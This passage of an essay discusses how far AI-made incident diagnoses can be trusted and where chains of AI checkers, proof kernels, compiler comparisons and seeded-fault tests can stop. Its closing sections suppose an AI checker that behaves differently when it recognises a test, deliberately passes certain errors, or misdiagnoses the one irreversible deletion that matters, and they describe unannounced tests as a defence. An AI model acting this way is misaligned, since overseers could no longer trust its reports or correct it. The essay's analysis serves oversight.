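If such tests are expensive, a team has to choose where to use them. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) focuses on close votes, where one more vote can change the result, and cites a system that calls a logic solver when five models split three to two. This saves money but never tests a unanimous mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks some approvals against evidence, when the judges are likely to have missed the same false claim. For diagnoses, it would be sensible to test a sample of the unanimous approvals too, given how often Kohli's judges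 were unanimously wrong.

### JustDiag: a dispute between explanations

Having checkers argue for rival causes should counteract tunnel vision. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, published in June, describe a system that organises such a dispute:

1. A coordinating AI proposes several explanations of an incident.
2. It divides each into claims that the available data could support or contradict.
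3. AI "experts" in areas such as storage and networks examine the data and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
4. The coordinator ranks the explanations. An explanation gains for each supported claim and loses for each contradicted one.
5. The system declares the case resolved or provisionally resolved, looks for more evidence, or reports that it is stalled.

When a case stalls, JustDiag still reports a leading explanation, the remaining alternatives and a suggested next check, so an engineer at least knows what to test. In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and slow storage. A version of the system without the structured dispute marked the case resolved and identified the disks as the cause. JustDiag ranked an application overloaded by connections as the most likely cause, but reported that it couldn't yet rule out the alternatives.

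The researchers tried both versions on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. Another AI, GPT-5.4, scored the final diagnoses against accounts written by engineers, and scored the records of each investigation separately. With the structured dispute, the average diagnosis score rose from 51.0 to 57.7, and the average record score rose from 44.0 to 50.5. The system completed 62 cases, down from 65, and processed about 40% more text.

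The improvement in the diagnoses is encouraging, particularly because the incidents were real. The score for the record is weaker evidence, since it rewards things JustDiag is built to write down, such as alternatives and contradictions. Both scores also depend on an AI judge.

It is unclear how much the competition between explanations contributed. On a subset of ten incidents, removing it slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8, while removing the claim-by-claim verdicts lowered the score to 45.9. Ten incidents are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that breaking an explanation into checkable claims may be more useful than having several explanations compete.

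The experts aren't independent, either. They run on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and receive the current favourite explanation along with the shared record. The ranking adds up their verdicts, so if three experts rely on the same misleading graph, that one piece of evidence can count three times in the favourite's favour. Bi and colleagues say the ranking is not a probability. A stricter version would give one expert only the symptom and the raw data, and ask it for the best case against the favourite.

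### When a weaker checker is enough

A company may want a cheap model to check an expensive one, or may have no model as capable as the one that made the diagnosis. A less capable checker can work if the diagnosis comes with a witness, such as the two lines that repair `find`, because even a simple script can test the witness.

Checking works much less well if the checker has to rely on its own opinion. Kim and colleagues showed that a model that grades others against its own answers underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own are wrong. It also overrates weaker models that make the same mistakes it does.

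*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite a program but couldn't run it. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

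When GPT reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones and fixed only three wrong ones. Claude's review greatly improved GPT's programs, but the result was no better than having Claude write them in the first place. These reviewers could replace the work, so they could do more harm than a checker that can only ask for another look.

One advantage of weak checkers is that they tend to make different mistakes from strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Suppose a weak checker passes 40% of wrong diagnoses, and the same share of those a strong checker has missed. It would reduce the 20 wrong diagnoses left in the earlier example to eight, whereas the second strong checker, with its correlated errors, left 12. But if the weak checker also rejected 30% of right diagnoses, it would reopen 228 correctly diagnosed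 cases to catch 12 wrong diagnoses. Such a checker is more useful for choosing which cases to test than for giving a final verdict.

### When another layer is worth having

If another checker can't detect the error that the earlier ones missed, it adds confidence without making the diagnosis more reliable. This happens when every checker reads the same incomplete log, or when each checks only that the explanation is consistent. Chang tested a judge of the second kind, which looks for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its conclusion. By design, it passes reasoning that is wrong but consistent. Ten such judges in a row would still pass a consistent explanation that identifies the wrong component as the cause.

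The extra confidence can do harm. In the example with two dependent checkers, one in 61 accepted diagnoses is wrong. An engineer who believed the checkers were independent would expect one in 362, and might skip a test worth running. If a third checker then approved everything that reached it, the same 12 wrong diagnoses would remain, each with three approvals.

Even so, the case for layering is strong when mistakes have serious consequences. Two dependent checkers let through 40% fewer wrong diagnoses than one, and groups of AI-written programs failed about a third as often as single programs despite their shared faults. Song's reviewers also found partly different errors. Layering helps as long as the checkers sometimes disagree when one of them is wrong, even if they aren't fully independent.

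Disagreement between checkers is also useful in itself. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways also used a pair of programs, and turned the signals red when the results differed. A team could use two AI checkers similarly, sending every diagnosis they disagree on to a person or a test, and treating their agreement as little more evidence than one checker's opinion.

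## Where the chain of checkers can stop

However many checkers a team uses in sequence, somebody has to accept the last verdict without a further check. According to the regress argument, this means the original diagnosis can't be trusted. The argument has three premises: a diagnosis needs a check, a check is worth something only if there is reason to trust the checker, and only a further check can provide that reason. Anyone who wants to justify stopping has to say which premise is wrong and why one stopping place is better than another.

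### Endless chain, circle or stopping point

*Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written around 200 CE by the Greek physician and sceptic Sextus Empiricus, describes the same problem for beliefs in general. It argues that the reasons for a belief continue forever, go in a circle or stop at an assumption. Sextus recommended suspending judgment. An engineer whose customers can't log in still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing is one of the choices.

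Later philosophers have defended each of the three options. Infinitists accept the endless chain and hold that a person only needs to have another reason available whenever somebody asks for one. The main objection is that each reason passes on only the support it gets from the next, so it is unclear where any support originates. A team that could always call one more AI reviewer would face the same problem, because the possibility of another review is not evidence about the diagnosis.

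Coherentists accept a kind of circle, in which beliefs justify one another by fitting together. But a false story can fit together as well as a true one. An AI that misunderstands `-mtime` can write code, a test and an explanation that agree perfectly. Coherentists can reply that beliefs also have to fit what people observe, but then much of the justification comes from the observations.

Foundationalists accept a stopping point. Critics reply that stopping is arbitrary if nothing makes the last belief more likely to be true than a guess, and that if something does, one apparently needs a reason to think so, which continues the chain. Some foundationalists answer that the last belief only has to come from a reliable source, even if no one has confirmed that the source is reliable. That may explain how a small child knows it is raining, but a company choosing between AI checkers has to find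 out which ones are reliable.

Defenders of the endless chain and the circle can accept all three premises of the regress but deny that either one leaves the diagnosis unsupported. Engineers mostly prefer to stop. They can stop at a checker short enough for a person to understand, at two tools unlikely to be wrong in the same way, or at a checker with a good record on known cases. Each of these denies the third premise, because the reason for trust comes from something other than the result of another check. Stopping because a mistake would do little harm denies the first premise, since it lets an engineer act on a diagnosis that nobody has fully checked.

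### A checker short enough to read

People can trust the answers of a program that is too complicated to trust if each answer comes with a witness. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that work this way. Given an input x, a certifying algorithm returns an answer y and a witness w. A separate checker accepts the answer only if w proves that y is correct for x.

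Suppose an engineer wants to update a network of servers in two batches, and no two linked servers may be in the same batch. An ordinary program would answer only "possible" or "impossible". A certifying program that answers "possible" also returns the two batches, and the checker looks at each link once to confirm that it joins servers from different batches. If the program answers "impossible", it also returns a closed loop with an odd number of links. Servers around a loop must alternate between batches, so if the number of links is odd, the first server would have to be in both batches. The checker only has to confirm that the links exist, that they form a loop and that their number is odd.

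The engineer doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or why one exists whenever the answer is "impossible". But McConnell and colleagues stress that the user must easily understand why the witness proves the answer. Otherwise, even a short checker would only shift the user's trust from the program to the checker's designer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes how to prove by machine that such checkers are correct, including a checker that fits on one page.

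This stopping point is fallible because people can misread a page. It is still much better than an arbitrary one, since the reader has a reason to trust the checker and anyone with doubts can read the same page.

Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Large tools, which may contain bugs, search for a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A faulty search tool can waste time or fail, but according to *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, only the kernel can accept a theorem.

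The checkers can also form a chain, and *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes one with 11 checkers. The first accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary review. Each later one accepts new kinds of step, which make proofs shorter. The checker that people have to judge for themselves is therefore the simplest one, at the bottom of the chain, whereas in the pessimistic argument about AI supervisors the uncertified one is at the top.

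### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Nobody could have read the whole proof in that time, but certifying it didn't require anyone to do so.

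*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the checks, which Sutherland ran with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Two independent checkers accepted the whole proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one construction that the proof uses. Sutherland listed this result as "declined", and a newer version accepted the proof.

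Lean's developers had long recommended using several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would not be in the others. In July, however, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that a week-old version of nanoda, another checker, accepted it too, through an unrelated bug. Experts had relied on Lean's kernel for years, but its small size was not enough to make it safe. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that people had found very few serious bugs in the kernel until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them.

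Breitner's remedy was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under his supervision and proved to accept only valid proofs. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the official kernel checked that proof, and con-leche is itself supposed to be a check on the official kernel. Despite this apparent circularity, a false theorem could get past both only if the kernel were wrong about con-leche and con-leche also had a fault that let that particular theorem through. The argument also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that a computer correctly translated con-leche into a form it could run.

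Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. This is true for most people, but the authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Sutherland lists the commands, and the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

### What people still have to read

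A kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the intended one. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy. The Lean version is two lines long and means roughly that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts had already vetted this statement and the definition of the zeta function for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly this statement.

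A small slip can change what a statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

Other statements are too long to judge at a glance. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. Sometimes the formal statement differs from the paper's theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released in October with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

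A formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's result that solutions of certain fluid-flow equations can break down. They report that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true, just as a fix can be correct when the diagnosis behind it is false. An engineer can ignore such a mismatch unless they plan to reuse the explanation.

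### Why "this caused the outage" has no such statement

Some claims about software are short and exact. An engineer could specify, for example, that `find -mtime -n` lists a file if and only if the file is less than n days old, for every file and every whole number n. A proof that the repaired program meets this specification would cover all of these cases, which no number of test runs can do.

"The July update caused the outage" is a different kind of claim. Microsoft's explanation of its November failure involves missing capacity, traffic arriving from Teams, and servers with many processor cores competing for a lock. Stating it formally would require a causal model of the sort Halpern uses, with equations for how long a server waits at each level of load and where its traffic goes when it stops responding. A kernel could confirm that the outage follows from the equations, but not that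 the equations describe Microsoft's servers on 12 November. Checking the equations against the servers takes measurements, and Microsoft's own account of the missing capacity changed within days. A wrong equation would do the same damage as the overlooked zero in Fermat's theorem, and in an AI-built system, nobody may know the components well enough to notice it.

The symptom often has no exact definition either. Users complained in March that Claude had become forgetful, and no specification defines how much an AI model may forget.

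Parts of a diagnosis can still be suitable for proof if they are claims about code, such as "this function can return without releasing the lock" or "the second call to `get_comp_type` never receives the minus sign." An engineer can ask for proofs of these claims and keep experiments for claims about what the running system did.

### When the tools might be compromised

Reading a checker's source code is little help if the computer runs something else. A program called a compiler translates source code into an executable, the form that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler could insert malicious code into the programs it compiles without leaving a trace in any source code.

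Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, began with a compiler altered to recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password while translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. After compiling the altered source once, the attacker can restore the original. The source of both programs then shows no sign of the attack, but every new compiler built with the altered one still carries both changes. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack could work through other tools, and even through the instructions built into hardware.

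This threatens the previous stopping point, since even a one-page checker has to pass through a compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a comparison. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself from its own source, and the test has three steps:

1. The engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler.
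2. The engineer uses the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. The engineer compares the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 will differ from the suspect executable because another compiler produced it, but if that compiler worked correctly, the program will behave as the source specifies. If the suspect compiler also behaves as the source specifies, the two must translate the same source into the same output, so the files compared in step 3 will be identical. If the suspect compiler has been adding hidden code to the compilers it builds, the new file will lack that code and the files will differ. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry.

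The test depends on substantial assumptions. The second compiler must not contain a trick that affects this particular translation, and it must interpret the programming language as the source requires. The suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. The engineer must also trust the program that compares the files and the machines that run the test. Wheeler found that companies often can't rebuild an executable by the process that supposedly created it, because they haven't recorded everything that went into it. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

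Wheeler argues that checking a compiler against a second one still works despite Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs share mistakes. Their programs had to agree on a million varied tests, whereas here only one input matters, the compiler's source. A trick that copies itself into every new compiler also takes deliberate and clever work, so an unrelated compiler is very unlikely to contain the same one by accident. An ordinary bug that both compilers share could still go undetected. Most important for the regress, nobody has to certify either compiler completely. The engineer needs only justified confidence that the second one doesn't contain a matching trick, and an attacker would have to corrupt both.

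As a related precaution, Lean's developers had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the new version follows the same checking procedure. De Moura thinks the tools that build and run the two versions are very unlikely to contain the same bug.

This kind of comparison works because there is exactly one right output. But two AIs can describe the same root cause in different words, and if a third AI decides whether the descriptions match, its opinion needs checking too. The method is more useful for checking the tools that supply the evidence. If an AI wrote the program that counts errors in the logs, an engineer can count them again with an unrelated tool and compare the totals. Matching totals still don't show that those errors were the right thing to count.

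### Testing a checker on known cases

An AI's opinion about a diagnosis usually comes with no short proof, and there is no exact copy to compare it with. Physicists have had the same difficulty with new instruments. In 1969, Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminium cylinders to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Other groups built detectors and found nothing convincing.

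The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the scientists, used the dispute in *Changing Order* (1985) to illustrate the experimenter's regress. Scientists can't know whether a good detector should register waves until they know whether detectable waves are arriving, and they need a good detector to find that out. Each side could therefore dismiss the other's instrument for giving what it considered the wrong result. Collins argued that experiments alone could not break this circle, and that social factors helped to end the dispute. An engineer can fall into the same circle by trusting a checker because it approves correct diagnoses, and believing the diagnoses are correct because the checker approves them.

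Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in the 1990s that scientists can test an instrument on a signal they have produced themselves. Weber's critics had put pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, which his method could detect better. But the critics had also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves.

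Seeded faults can test an AI checker as the pulses tested the detectors. A team plants faults in a copy of its system, has several AIs diagnose the resulting failures, and labels each diagnosis right or wrong using its record of the planted faults. It then gives the checker all the diagnoses without the labels. Suppose there are 60 wrong diagnoses and 200 right ones, and the checker rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. It has caught 50% of the errors and raised false alarms on 5% of the correct diagnoses. With only 60 wrong cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%.

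The chain of checkers can stop at a test that uses a fault the team made itself, because the team already knows the correct diagnosis and doesn't need another judge whose opinion is in doubt. One could still call this test a check on the checker, in which case the third premise survives.

Even the team that planted a fault can be wrong about what caused a failure, because the fault may do nothing while something else is responsible. The team should therefore remove the fault and confirm that the symptom goes away. The team also can't tell every step by which a fault spread just from knowing where it began, which is why OpenRCA 2.0 needed a separate method to establish the causal paths.

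### Are planted faults like real ones?

Weber's objection also applies to software. Testers usually plant kinds of faults that somebody has already thought of, and these tend to appear suddenly and one at a time. The Windows defect behind Microsoft's outage did visible damage only when several other conditions coincided, and few testers would think to plant a fault like that.

Even when a test set contains only familiar faults, a checker's average score can mislead if their proportions differ from those in real use. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong diagnoses when the fault is easy and 10% when it is hard. On a test set where 90% of the wrong diagnoses concern easy faults, it catches 82% overall. In real use, other tools may already have dealt with most of the easy faults. If half of the wrong diagnoses that reach the checker concern hard faults, it catches only 50%. A team should record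 results for each kind of fault separately, then weight them by how often each kind reaches the checker in its own system.

The team can also test the checker on old incidents whose causes are well established. These faults are real, but they are probably easier than average because somebody managed to find them. An AI may also have read about the public ones during training. It makes sense to use both planted faults and old incidents because their weaknesses differ. If a checker does well on planted faults and badly on old incidents, the team knows not to rely on its score for the planted ones.

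The other worry is that the checker may behave differently when somebody is testing it. An AI that recognises a test might work more carefully than usual, or it might deliberately let certain errors through only when it isn't being tested. It may also perform differently simply because a clean copy of a system lacks the half-finished changes and years of confusing logs found in the real one.

Unannounced tests, which physicists have used, are a good answer to part of this problem. In September 2010, a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly added an artificial signal to the data. Their colleagues studied it for months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was a test. A software team can similarly mix diagnoses of planted faults into the checker's ordinary work without telling the checker or most of the staff. The few people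 who know have to make sure nobody acts on the false diagnoses.

Calibrating a checker on planted cases works only if those cases look ordinary. The team can test this by asking another AI to pick them out from a mixed set. If it succeeds, the checker may be able to do so too. Failure is some reassurance, but the checker might still use a clue that the other AI missed. Calibration is therefore much stronger evidence about a checker that makes honest mistakes than about one that is trying to pass the test. A proof kernel doesn't have this weakness, since anyone can rerun it on the proof in question.

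### When another check costs too much

None of these methods makes a diagnosis certain, and an engineer doesn't always need it to be. Another check is worth making as long as

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > cost of the check

In the earlier example with two dependent checkers, 12 of the 812 diagnoses that both accepted were wrong, or about 1.5%. Suppose a further check would catch half of those, and acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $50,000. Then the check is worth 12/812 × 0.5 × $50,000, or about $370 per diagnosis, so a $100 test would be worth running but a $3,000 investigation wouldn't.

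If a check finds nothing wrong, the next one is less useful because fewer errors remain. The table assumes that each check catches half of the remaining errors and never rejects a correct diagnosis.

| Extra check | Wrong diagnoses before it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 812 | $370 |
| Second | 6 of 806 | $186 |
| Third | 3 of 803 | $93 |

If each check costs $100, the engineer should make two and stop. Each further check brings less benefit for the same price, so the chain ends after a finite number of steps even if no checker is perfect. In practice it should usually end sooner, because checkers tend to miss the same errors and the second check would probably catch less than half of what the first one missed.

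The rule leaves out false alarms. If the extra check also rejects 5% of correct diagnoses, and reopening an investigation costs $2,000, false alarms cost about $99 per diagnosis, which reduces the check's value to about $271. Delay also costs money. During an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, a five-minute check costs at least $5,000, so it can make sense to try a safe fix first and investigate the explanation later.

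The numbers in the formula also need checking, so the regress returns. It is milder, though, because the engineer needs to know only which side of the threshold the answer falls on. A $20 test is still worth running unless the $370 estimate is more than 18 times too high. When the two amounts being compared are close, the wrong choice costs little on average.

The right amount of checking depends on what the diagnosis will be used for. If an AI blames a feature flag, turning it off is easy to reverse, and a mistake may waste only a few minutes. Suppose instead that an AI blames corrupted records and recommends permanently deleting them. If the diagnosis is wrong, the company loses $20 million worth of data. With the same 12 in 812 chance of error and the same 50% catch rate, another check is now worth about $148,000. The company also has a reason to wait that it doesn't have with the flag,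 because it can still delete the records tomorrow but can't restore them once they are gone.

Making the action reversible may be better still. If keeping a copy of the records would reduce the loss from $20 million to $50,000, the copy is worth about $295,000, roughly twice as much as the check. The copy helps whenever the diagnosis is wrong, even if the check would have missed the error. For a loss that the company couldn't survive, even these figures are too low, because they average over many diagnoses and the company gets only one chance.

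The rule is least reliable when errors are deliberate. The 12 in 812 is an average over all accepted diagnoses, and an AI trying to do harm could be right about every feature flag but wrong about the one deletion that mattered. For irreversible actions, a team should therefore require a copy, or a test of that particular diagnosis whose result doesn't depend on any AI's opinion, rather than rely on a checker's average record.
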